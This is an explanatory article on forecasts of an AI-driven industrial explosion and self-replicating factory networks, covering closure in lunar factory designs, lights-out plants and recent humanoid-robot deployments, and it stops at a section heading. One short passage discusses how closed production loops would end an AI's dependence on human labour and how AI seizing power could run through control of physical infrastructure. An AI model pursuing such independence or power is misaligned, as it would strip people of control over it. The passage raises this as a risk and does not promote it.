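# Forecasts of fully automated physical production and self-replicating factories

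## What fully automated production means and why people forecast it

Fully automated production means making physical goods without human labour at any stage. Machines controlled by artificial intelligence would dig the ore, refine it, shape the parts, assemble the product, construct the buildings and repair whatever broke. No industry works this way from end to end today. A small group of researchers has begun to forecast how fast physical output could grow if one did, and their forecasts differ from those of most economists by a factor of ten or more.

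The data centres that house AI still take a lot of human labour to build. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe has been building a 1.2-gigawatt campus for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Crusoe thanked the 7,000 electricians and other tradespeople who came to the site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Texas Standard, a radio news programme, put the workforce at about 6,000 and the number of permanent jobs afterwards at about 300. Data centres in Georgia also create many short-term construction jobs but need few staff afterwards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026). A recruiter told Scripps News for *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* that the trades data centres need most are carpenters, electricians,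 heavy equipment operators, concrete workers and general labourers.

Other people make the equipment that goes inside a data centre. Energy Central, an energy industry site, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia, where workers called winders coil miles of paper-insulated copper wire by hand to make transformers the size of a garage. Each unit takes four to six weeks, and the craft takes three to five years to master. Making the wire requires more workers to mine the copper, smelt it and draw it. Data centres also need staff to keep them running once they open. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* describes how Kurt Bogle, who oversaw seven data-centre buildings and about 150 staff, had to find a spare transformer and arrange the swap without interrupting service after one failed a test in Thanksgiving week of 2022.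 Manufacturing, mining and construction employ about a quarter of all workers worldwide, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

A data centre would need none of these people only if machines did all their work, including winding, wiring, lifting and finding spare transformers. Machines would also have to build and repair the machines that do this work, or the human labour would just move one step up the supply chain.

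### Cognitive work, physical work and the closed loop

Cognitive work is work a person can do from a desk, such as design, planning, purchasing and software. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and adds that current systems are not close to it. An AGI could design an electrical transformer, order the copper and schedule the shifts, but it could not wind the coil without physical automation, which means motors, grippers and cameras controlled well enough to replace human hands.

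Much of physical production can be automated without causing unusually fast growth. Suppose a car plant replaces every worker with a robot but buys its robots from a firm that employs people. The plant can then expand only as fast as that firm can hire. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial history has followed this pattern. In their account, machines took over much of manufacturing but always needed people alongside them, so a growing stock of machines eventually ran short of workers.

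An industrial explosion is the rapid, compounding growth of physical output that would follow once automated factories can build more automated factories. This requires automated plants that can make everything further plants need, including the metals, the power stations and the chips that run the robots. The plants can then use their output to expand capacity, which yields more output, without anyone having to recruit workers.

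The definition concerns tonnes, kilowatt-hours and machines rather than gross domestic product (GDP), which matters when comparing forecasts. Binder does not convert his results into GDP, because goods would become so cheap that today's prices would no longer be a sensible measure. Haircuts and childcare might come to dominate measured GDP even as the number of factories kept doubling.

"Self-replicating robot" is a common but misleading shorthand for all this. A single robot probably could not copy itself, as *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note for the research organisation Forethought, points out, but a whole network of factories could. A robot arm needs gearboxes, a gearbox needs hardened steel and a grinding machine, and the grinding machine needs bearings, a motor and a controller, which other plants must supply. If one follows the chain far enough, it leads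 back to things that robots make.

Few of the machines in such a network would need to be humanoid. Humanoid robots would be useful early on, since most equipment is designed for human bodies, but engineers could later drop that constraint and, in Binder's example, bolt a tool directly onto an arm instead of having the arm grip it. The number of robots in the world is therefore a poor measure of how close the network is to being able to copy itself. For example, a million robots could not copy themselves if they all depended on one component that people wind by hand.

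### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the path into three stages. They shared the scheme as a rough research note to get feedback, and they do not think any stage is inevitable, because people could decide to stop.

**AI-directed human labour** needs no new robots. Workers would wear sensors or carry phones with cameras and microphones. AI systems would follow what each person does, give advice in real time, redesign the whole factory's process and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Many people would move into manual jobs because AI had taken over desk work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output might rise about tenfold, at a pace that would depend on regulation and how readily people adapted to taking instructions from software.

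**Fully autonomous robot factories** come next, because people can work only so efficiently and machines have to meet any further demand. The handover would be gradual. People would keep the tasks at which they had the largest advantage over robots, and those tasks would dwindle until robots did everything better than the best manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this is technically achievable because the human body shows that human dexterity is possible, and because evolution, a blind search, is unlikely to have reached the physical limit. This is a fair argument that such robots are possible, but it doesn't establish when they would arrive. The feedback loop starts at this stage, because robots and other machines can now collectively make more of themselves.

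Davidson and Hadshar use **nanotechnology** to mean very small machines that can build a very wide range of structures. Its appeal is speed, because small things take less time to build than large ones, and some bacteria can double in number within hours. Small objects also have more surface area relative to their volume, so they can absorb more material per unit of mass. This is by far the most speculative part of the scheme. Bacteria make copies of themselves, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that such simple organisms may be unable to work up to making complex machines. The forecasts of yearly doubling don't depend on this stage.

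### Why robots would come after AI, and spread more slowly

The order of the stages depends on the claim that AI will master desk work before manual work. Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons for this. The most important cognitive tasks, such as AI research, cover a fairly narrow range. Office work produces documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings that an AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Software also avoids the practical difficulties of working in the physical world.

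MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the obstacles to capable robots into control and cost. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's. They also mention a human-operated surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside, though their source is a paid advertisement from the manufacturer. The contrast suggests that control lags further behind than the mechanical parts.

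Binder uses that contrast to argue against a long delay, concluding that capable robots would arrive with AGI. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. If a good mind can do such work with crude hands, Binder argues, then an AI that can do every remote job should also be able to operate a robot, because the full range of remote work already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects behave.

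Because Binder's definition includes the word "every", an AI that writes software and contracts superbly but judges moving objects badly would not meet it, though it could still upend office work. If such an AI arrives years before one that meets the definition, Davidson and Hadshar are right about the order. If the two arrive close together, the delay on the control side mostly disappears.

Hardware would still take longer to scale up than AI software. Once developers have trained a powerful AI system, they can run millions of copies of it in parallel, while a perfected humanoid robot would still be years away from production in the millions. A complex factory also takes longer to build than the months needed to train an AI system.

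Davidson and Hadshar also compare how fast robots, AI chips and AI algorithms improve, but this argument is less convincing. They write that computation per dollar on AI chips doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. For robots they suggest a doubling every one to four years, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell 40% a year, after the bank had forecast 15–20%. The figure for chips is within the range for robots, and only algorithms clearly improve faster. The time it takes to build things is therefore a stronger reason to expect an industrial explosion to move more slowly than progress in AI.

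### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasts in this field come sometimes as a growth rate and sometimes as a doubling time. If a stock grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, then after *t* years it is e^(*gt*) times its original size. It has doubled when e^(*gt*) = 2, which gives

*t* = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / *g*.

A continuous growth rate of 0.7 a year means a doubling time of about one year, and 0.35 a year means about two. The increase over a full year is larger than the continuous rate because growth compounds within the year. At a rate of 0.7, for example, a stock of 100 machines becomes about 201 after twelve months.

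| Continuous rate, per year | Increase over one year | Doubling time | Size after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years | 1.35 times |
| 0.116 | 12% | 6 years | 3.2 times |
| 0.262 | 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 0.35 | 42% | 2 years | 33 times |
| 0.7 | 101% | 1 year | 1,100 times |
| 0.8 | 123% | 10 months | 3,000 times |

Some of these rows correspond to figures in the literature. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year in gross world product. The rate of 0.8 appears in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* (2026).

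The last column assumes that the rate holds for a decade, but scarce materials could slow it or better machines could speed it up. The effect on total output also depends on what is doubling. While there are few robots, their number can double several times with little change in total output.

### Who expects what

Forethought's researchers and Binder give some of the fastest forecasts. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that early doublings of self-replicating robots would each take around a year, although they give "a few years" in one passage of their appendix. Binder uses US government accounts of what each industry buys to estimate that the output of a fully automated economy would double in roughly a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks trends in AI and studies the limits on production. *The AI industrial explosion* lists a 2025 Epoch estimate among those that also come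 out near one year, assuming full automation.

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" restrain growth. These are tasks that limit total output because other tasks cannot replace them.

In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder replies that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen. Taken literally, this is fair, since human labor cannot limit output in an economy that has automated every task. But the disagreement is then about how long the last few tasks will take to automate and how much output can grow in the meantime, and input-output tables cannot settle either question.

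### Why the speed matters

Davidson and MacAskill say in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention given to the intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement in AI driven by AI systems doing AI research. Davidson and Hadshar expect fast industrial growth to speed up AI progress, because more power plants and chip factories mean more computing power for training and running AI, and because some technologies cannot advance until somebody builds the facilities to test them. They also expect strong incentives to pursue this growth, since cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone a standard of comfort that only the very rich have now.

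The same factories could make weapons. A state with an automated industrial base could produce more shells and drones than its rivals without employing defence workers. Binder calculates that if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states' economies might grow fastest, since their governments can reinvest a larger share of output and ignore environmental rules. Automation would also give such governments less reason to keep their citizens content. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder thinks much of their accountability rests on that need.

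AI systems also depend on people at present, so one that turned against people today would still need them to wind its transformers, wire its buildings and find spare parts. A closed production loop would end that dependence, and a faster industrial explosion would end it sooner. Davidson and Hadshar observe that many of the ways AI might seize power involve its control of new physical infrastructure.

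## What a factory must make for itself before it can copy itself

A production loop closes when the machines in it can make every machine in it. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself. Some people thought self-copying was impossible in principle because the machine would need a description of itself, and that description, as part of the machine, would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

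Von Neumann's design has a constructor (A), which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier (B), which duplicates any tape, and a controller (C), which runs the other two. It also has a tape that describes A, B and C but leaves itself out. Copying then takes three steps:

1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which follows it as instructions and builds a new A, B and C.
2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which duplicates the marks without interpreting them.
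3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the self-reproducing machines of the mid-20th century, explains that this double use of the tape avoids the regress. The machine has to follow the tape to build its offspring, and copy the tape so that the offspring can also reproduce.

Von Neumann proved that the scheme works on an imaginary grid, in which each square takes one of 29 states and responds only to its four neighbours. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento) later described an implementation. Von Neumann only sketched a physical version, in which a machine in a stockroom with unlimited spare parts picks up parts at random, checks each against its instructions and joins the ones it needs. According to *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), he ignored fuel and energy, and the chassis alone would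 have had an estimated 32,000 parts.

Most of the difficulty of self-replication lies in making the parts. If a machine is supplied with complex enough parts, copying itself is trivial. For example, a robot that only had to push a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would count as reproducing itself. Any claim of self-replication therefore depends on what parts and materials the machine starts with and who made them.

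### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, a team at a NASA summer study tried to design a factory that could copy itself without a stock of ready-made parts. The team's report is a chapter of *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Its most detailed design starts with a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. Mining robots dig around the rim and haul soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the elements with acid. A fabrication sector casts parts in plaster moulds and trims them with lasers, and other robots assemble the parts to expand the factory.

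| Subsystem | Estimated mass, tonnes |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, repair, storage and transport | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The low total is an underestimate because it omits the electronics plant. The team's summary table lists that plant separately at 3 tonnes, while its appendix on parts, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, lists it at 7 tonnes.

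The team chose the seed's mass of 100 tonnes and its replication time of one year rather than deriving them. That mass was roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and some of the chemical equipment would not have worked at a much smaller scale. The team then estimated what a seed would need to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year, including about 1.7 megawatts of power. Because the study assumed the one-year replication time, it isn't evidence that a factory could copy itself in a year.

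The report also claims that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years". These are working years, and each takes two calendar years in the team's table, presumably because solar-powered machines would stand idle through the lunar night. The figure also depends on every finished machine immediately helping to build the next copy, which makes the stock grow about 2.7-fold per working year. If each unit built only its own replica, the stock would double every working year, and output after twenty calendar years would be about 51,000 tonnes a year.

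### What closure means

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a production system supplies for itself. The NASA team broke it down as follows:

- Matter closure: the system can obtain and process every material it consists of.
- Parts closure: if someone took the whole factory apart, down to the screws, the factory could make every piece.
- Energy closure: the system generates enough power, in the right form, to build its own replacement.
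- Information closure: the system directs all the work itself.

For everything a factory needs to copy itself, engineers have to ask whether the factory can make it at all, make enough of it and make it fast enough. A fully closed factory still takes in soil and sunlight, but nobody has to send it components or instructions.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that the NASA team aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily of information. The design called for no further shipments of parts once the seed had landed, though Earth might still have sent instructions, and the team acknowledged that workers there could steer the robots remotely while the hardware copied itself. The team needed that option because the mining robots' vision required more advanced AI than existed in 1980. An AGI that could also control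 robots would provide the missing intelligence, but engineers would still have to achieve closure of materials, parts and energy.

Less ambitious designs import more. A study hosted by the National Space Society describes a space factory that would not replicate itself. It would produce about 100,000 tonnes of satellite components a year, including about 4,400 tonnes from Earth, and final assembly would add another 3,400 tonnes of Earth-made components. The imports are materials the Moon lacks or components that are too hard to make in space. Freitas and Merkle put closure for such non-replicating designs at 90–96%. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that a body needs but cannot make.

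The NASA team never showed that its own design had parts closure. In the appendix, they assumed an average part mass of 0.1 kilograms, which implies about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. To prove closure rigorously, they would have had to list every part and show that the factory could make each in time. They thought this proof would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. Instead, they argued that closure was plausible because most machines consist of bolts, shafts, springs, wires and similar parts, and casting, extrusion, metal vapour and lasers can make most of those. They conceded that they did not yet have a satisfactory answer to the problems of parts and assembly closure.

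### Why the last few per cent are hardest

For materials, the team could calculate the cost of the last few per cent. The extraction ratio is the mass of soil a factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of finished machinery:

*extraction ratio* = share of the element in the machine / (share in the soil × fraction recovered).

Suppose a machine is half aluminium and 1% copper. In the report's data, lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium but only 14.4 parts per million copper, and the plant recovers 93% of each element. Each kilogram of machine then requires about 8 kilograms of soil for its aluminium and about 750 for its copper. Because one batch of soil can yield all the elements, the element that requires the most soil determines how much the robots have to dig.

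The team compared three lists of ingredients. With any of them, a factory could reach 90% closure by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Reaching 100% would take 2,984 kilograms for a factory with the 84 elements that American industry used, but only 45 for the lunar design, because the team had cut its list to 18 elements. Careful design can therefore make full closure much easier, but the team still thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

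Parts are harder because every new part may need a new tool, and the tool has parts too. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *m* further kinds that are not yet on the list. Those need more in turn, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *m*), for *m* below 1.

The list ends at 2,000 kinds of part if *m* is 0.5, at 10,000 if it is 0.9, and at 100,000 if it is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. In practice it does end, because tools have many uses. A lathe that cuts shafts for a mining robot can also cut shafts for lathes. Freitas and Merkle quote an argument that United States factories prove closure is possible, since together they evidently produce more factories. This is right about matter and energy, but people work in all those factories, and the argument doesn't show how small a closed system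 could be. In 1982 the NASA team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

A plant can also make all the parts of its product without being able to make the equipment it runs on. Freitas and Merkle describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. The plant made nearly every part of a car, but to copy itself it would also have had to make its own furnaces, presses and railway.

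A factory that can make nearly all of its own mass may still be unable to copy itself if it cannot make computer chips. A commentator quoted by Freitas and Merkle notes that producing a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, which puts microelectronics at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts, the parts a factory must import. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a chip-making machine may outweigh the chips inside it by about 35,000 to one. If it could make all its parts except those chips, it would be 99.997% closed by mass, but it would not run without them. Chip production also needs far purer materials and finer tolerances than the rest of a factory.

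Light imports help a lunar base because 96% closure by mass cuts what rockets must carry to 4% of what it would otherwise be. On Earth, freight is cheap, so the weight of the missing parts matters much less than how much human labour goes into them and how fast their makers can expand.

### Growth on imported parts

Consider a system that makes 95% of its own mass and imports the other 5%. It starts at 100 tonnes and can double every year as long as the imports arrive. In the first year it makes 95 tonnes of new equipment and needs 5 tonnes of imports to finish it. In the tenth year it needs 2,560 tonnes of imports.

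Now suppose that suppliers can send at most 50 tonnes a year. Fifty tonnes is 5% of 1,000, so the system can never add more than 1,000 tonnes a year, however large it gets. It doubles for four years, then grows linearly.

| End of year | Mass with unlimited imports, tonnes | 95% closure, imports capped at 50 tonnes a year | 99% closure, same cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
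| 6 | 6,400 | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 5,600 | 16,400 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 7,600 | 26,400 |

Raising closure from 95% to 99% makes the linear growth five times as fast, but it remains linear. Wear then puts a limit on total size. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year and its replacements need the same share of imports, the 95% system stops growing at 10,000 tonnes, when all 50 tonnes of imports go into repairs. In general the limit is

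*maximum mass* = yearly imports / (import share × share worn out each year).

If the supply of imports grows, the system can eventually grow only as fast as that supply. For an automated economy on Earth, "imports" means anything that still takes human labour to make, such as the robots a car plant buys from a firm with human workers. A small automated sector could double many times before its orders for hand-wound transformers or chips strained suppliers, because it can draw on everything the rest of the world already produces. A few early doublings would be weak evidence that the sector no longer needed goods made with human labour.

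Some designers plan to start with low closure and raise it over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models a lunar industry that begins with remotely operated machines that cannot fully replicate themselves, and makes more of its own equipment with each generation. The paper calculates that landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years would be enough to establish this industry. Its estimates of the industry's final mass range from 156 to 40,000 tonnes, depending on the assumptions.

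### What engineers have built

The NASA team proposed working towards full replication in stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Later robots would also assemble other useful products, then make their parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimated that the automation needed to make and assemble the parts could be available within 10 to 20 years, if someone funded a dedicated programme.

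Physical demonstrations have mostly dealt with assembly. Jones and colleagues describe a robot from 2003 that assembled a replica of itself from a few ready-made subsystems in 135 seconds. In 2005 another group stacked motorised cubes with electromagnets on their faces, and the stack copied itself when people supplied more cubes. Both machines depended on complicated parts made by others, so they come close to the robot with the fuse.

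RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes some of its own parts, and people assemble them. It melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers to form brackets, mounts and other structural pieces. Owners have to buy the rest, including motors, metal rods, screws and electronics. The designers tried to avoid components that are hard to make. They rejected any printing process that used a laser, because a printer was unlikely to be able to make one, and they avoided machining because the cutting forces require a massive cast base. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* describes how Sells had a printer make a set of its own parts and assembled them into a working copy.

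The RepRap project says on its website that its machine makes 70% of itself. That figure depends on whether one counts the parts, weighs them or adds up their prices. The project also says that future versions will make their own circuitry, but not their chips.

Jones and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 of the printers existed after two and a half years. If all of them descended from a single machine, their number doubled about every ten weeks. That is about five times as fast as the yearly doubling that Binder and Forethought's researchers estimate for a fully automated economy. The printers could multiply this quickly because they relied on a world market in cheap motors and electronics and on hobbyists willing to assemble them. The designers intended this reliance. They compare people to the bees that pollinate clover, and ask why a machine on Earth should reproduce without help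 when almost no living thing does so without other species. This is a good argument for a useful household printer, but a production system meant to grow without human labour would need machines to do the work those people did.

For full closure, *Are self replicating machines feasible* (Ellery, 2016) requires a factory to make every component of itself and every tool that makes those components. In 2011 Jones and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made a machine that could copy itself from raw materials without assistance, and recent papers on space industry still treat such a machine as a proposal. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) outlines a lunar industry that recycles its chemicals and runs on nuclear fission, but that industry would need material from asteroids to reach full closure.

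Engineers have so far worked on separate pieces of such a system. According to *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026), several groups have made construction elements from simulated lunar soil by heating it, microwaving it or printing with it. These elements are for structures such as landing pads and shielding, which are among the easiest things for a factory to make for itself. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) lists robotic assembly on Earth and the printing of plastic and metal in space as separate starting points. It suggests that engineers could combine these with materials testing, storage and quality checks over the next few decades for a limited range of products, but an unattended industrial network would require more.

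## How much factory work machines do without people today

Parts of some factories already run for days with nobody inside. Engineers call such a plant, or section of a plant, a lights-out factory. The best-known example belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company that uses its industrial robots to make more of them. In *Fade to Black*, a 2003 article in *Business 2.0*, Null and Caulfield reported that FANUC had worked this way since 2001. Its machines produced about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

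Cutting metal parts is among the easiest factory work to leave unattended. During the day, workers clamp metal blanks onto pallets and load the pallets into racks. Overnight, a crane or robot feeds them to machine tools, which repeat the same program for each blank, swap worn cutters for spares and measure the finished surfaces with a probe. If a machine has a fault it cannot correct, it stops until someone fixes it. People still clear the metal chips, refill the coolant, restock the cutters, repair breakdowns and set up the machines for the next part. An unattended run lasts until the blanks or cutters are used up or something breaks.

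Chinese companies call such plants "dark factories". The most publicised is Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing, which opened in 2024. Xiaomi said that machines carried out all the "key processes" there, so people may still do some of the others. It put the plant's capacity at 10 million phones a year. That is about one every three seconds if the lines never stop, so the often-reported figure of one phone a second can only be a peak rate. Neither figure measures how often a technician has to step in.

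In 2015 Changying Precision Technology, which makes phone parts in Dongguan, replaced most of the 650 workers at one plant with robots, according to Chinese state media. It kept about 60 people, some to watch the production lines and others to run the control system. Phone parts suit automation because they are small, rigid and made in millions of identical copies.

### What went wrong at Tesla and Adidas

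Tesla tried to automate a much more varied job. In July 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected the company to be making 20,000 Model 3 cars a month by December. Tesla made 2,425 in the entire fourth quarter. Musk blamed part of the delay on the battery plant in Nevada, where Tesla had to rewrite the software for an automated line after a contractor failed to deliver. At the car plant in California, Tesla built an elaborate network of conveyors to bring parts to the line, then tore it out when it didn't work.

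One Tesla robot laid fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but it was bad at picking up fluffy material. Engineers eventually found that the cars didn't need the mats, and removed them and the robot. In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that humans were underrated. Tesla then added an assembly line in a tent, with more manual work, and reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June.

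Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein had warned about automating final assembly that March. They argued that a robot can tighten every bolt to the same torque but, unlike a worker, doesn't detect a crooked thread or a slightly misaligned fastener. Other carmakers had already tried this and retreated. The robots of 2018 mostly repeated fixed motions, so this experience is weaker evidence about robots that can see and adjust.

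Adidas's two highly automated "Speedfactories" had trouble with variety. The company opened them in Germany and near Atlanta to make shoes close to its customers and change designs quickly. Each was meant to produce about half a million pairs a year, while Adidas sold around 400 million in total. The equipment suited running shoes with knitted uppers and foam soles but could not easily make Adidas's many other types. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both plants and move some of the technology to suppliers in Asia, where it could use that technology for more products.

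The variety of parts would be a bigger problem for a factory network that had to copy itself. NASA's lunar design called for perhaps a thousand kinds of part, and an industrial economy uses far more. Many of the network's machines would make small batches, so they would need new fixtures, tools and programs much more often than machines in a phone plant do, and people now do most of that setup work.

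### Robots building robots at Liuzhou

UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen, opened a factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. The plant can make 10,000 robots a year, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026), and can finish a robot every ten minutes. UBTECH advertises the method as "robots making robots".

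The company's own robots mostly handle materials. 张 and 刘 (2026), in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, describe two models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, that unstack and stack boxes, load parts and carry them around the plant. Cameras let them handle boxes that are off-centre or newly arranged. Final assembly uses other equipment, including robotic arms that work beside people, lifting aids for heavy parts, driverless carts, and rotating benches that let a robot be assembled from all sides in one place. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types, and a dedicated system feeds the screws, sets the torque and records each tightening.

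UBTECH's robots work alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). Special-purpose machines, robotic arms and human workers together do much of the precise assembly, according to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, though the article doesn't name a source for this. The Latvian news site Mixnews points out that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do by themselves. Worker-hours per finished robot would be a useful measure, especially if it included maintenance and suppliers' work.

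The ten-minute interval is also easy to misread as the time it takes to build a robot. It is the gap between one finished robot and the next, and many robots are in the plant at once, each at a different stage. The relation is

*robots in the plant* = robots finished per hour × hours each one spends there.

Each robot is tested for more than four hours before it leaves the factory, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. At six finished robots an hour, at least 24 must be in testing at once. If assembly and testing together took 20 hours, about 120 robots would be in progress. UBTECH could cut the interval between finished robots from ten minutes to five by adding a second identical line, but each robot would take just as long to build. Forecasts of self-replication need to account for this production time as well as the output rate, because a robot cannot help build others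 until it is finished.

UBTECH could reach its target of "over 10,000" robots a year with an ordinary single shift, so the target doesn't imply round-the-clock production. At one robot every ten minutes, a line running eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would make 12,000. Running day and night all year, it would make about 52,600. The company may instead be planning longer hours and allowing for a lot of stoppages.

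No count of the robots finished at Liuzhou appears to have come out by the end of November 2026. In October, IT之家's *优必选机器人再进车企* repeated the planned capacity. UBTECH said it had shipped the first of its fourth-generation industrial humanoids in late September from a plant with a 10,000-a-year target, according to 최's *화웨이 잠시 비켜! 선전의 새 간판기업 유비테크*, but the article doesn't make clear whether that plant was Liuzhou. At the end of November, 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* still described delivering more than 10,000 industrial robots as a plan for 2026 and 2027. Other companies do publish counts. PrimeBOT, which makes consumer robots, announced its 5,000th and 10,000th machines two weeks apart, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*.

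UBTECH has made its robots easier to assemble. It says that its next model, the Walker S3, has half as many screws as its predecessor and 66% fewer bundles of wiring, and that final assembly is 40% less complex, according to IT之家's *优必选发布全新一代工业人形机器人 Walker S3，供应链全链条国产化率超 93%*. UBTECH doesn't explain how it measured complexity. Wiring is limp, like Tesla's mats, and so is hard for robots to handle. Using less of it may help automation more than a better robot hand would.

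Agile Robots, a company in Munich, also uses robots to assemble robots, including its own humanoid. People still make the hands and do the final assembly, according to Koetsier's *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026).

### A humanoid robot on a car line

The most detailed public record of a humanoid robot doing factory work comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure, an American start-up, supplied a robot called Figure 02, which took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed three of them on a fixture. Conventional industrial robots then welded the three parts together.

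Early publicity greatly overstated the robots' work. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at the plant at any time, and that it had practised outside production hours until some time in March. It then began doing the same task during live production.

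According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, including testing, while BMW says ten months in a press release by Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is only about 125 shifts, or six months of working days.

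BMW's line required a full cycle every 84 seconds, of which the robot had 37 seconds to load the three parts. Figure's totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours work out to 30,000 cycles averaging 150 seconds each. At that average, the robot loaded a little over half as many parts as it would have at the required pace without interruption. This doesn't prove the robot was too slow, because the running time may include waiting for the line, and Figure gives its totals only as minimums.

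Figure wanted its robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human interventions during a shift. It has not published the accuracy the robot achieved or the number of interventions. The second target is much harder to meet. A ten-hour shift contains about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so if each cycle succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a shift without a failure is *p*^428.

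| Cycles that succeed | Average failures per shift | Running time between failures | Chance of a shift with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.3 | 2.3 hours | 1.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.43 | 23 hours | 65% |
| 99.99% | 0.043 | 233 hours | 96% |

To work without help at 99% accuracy, the robot would have to notice and correct about four bad placements in a typical shift. Running unattended for 30 days, as FANUC's machines could, would take about 31,000 cycles, roughly as many as Figure 02 completed in the whole deployment. To have a 90% chance of completing them all without a failure, it could fail no more than about once in 290,000 cycles on average. A robot that can recover from its own mistakes can be much less accurate, so future trials should report recoveries as well as failures.

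In its next trial, announced in June 2026, BMW gives the newer Figure 03 robot a less predictable job. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to pick them up and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly workers need. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the line, where people fit the parts.

### Speed, and tasks a robot has not practised

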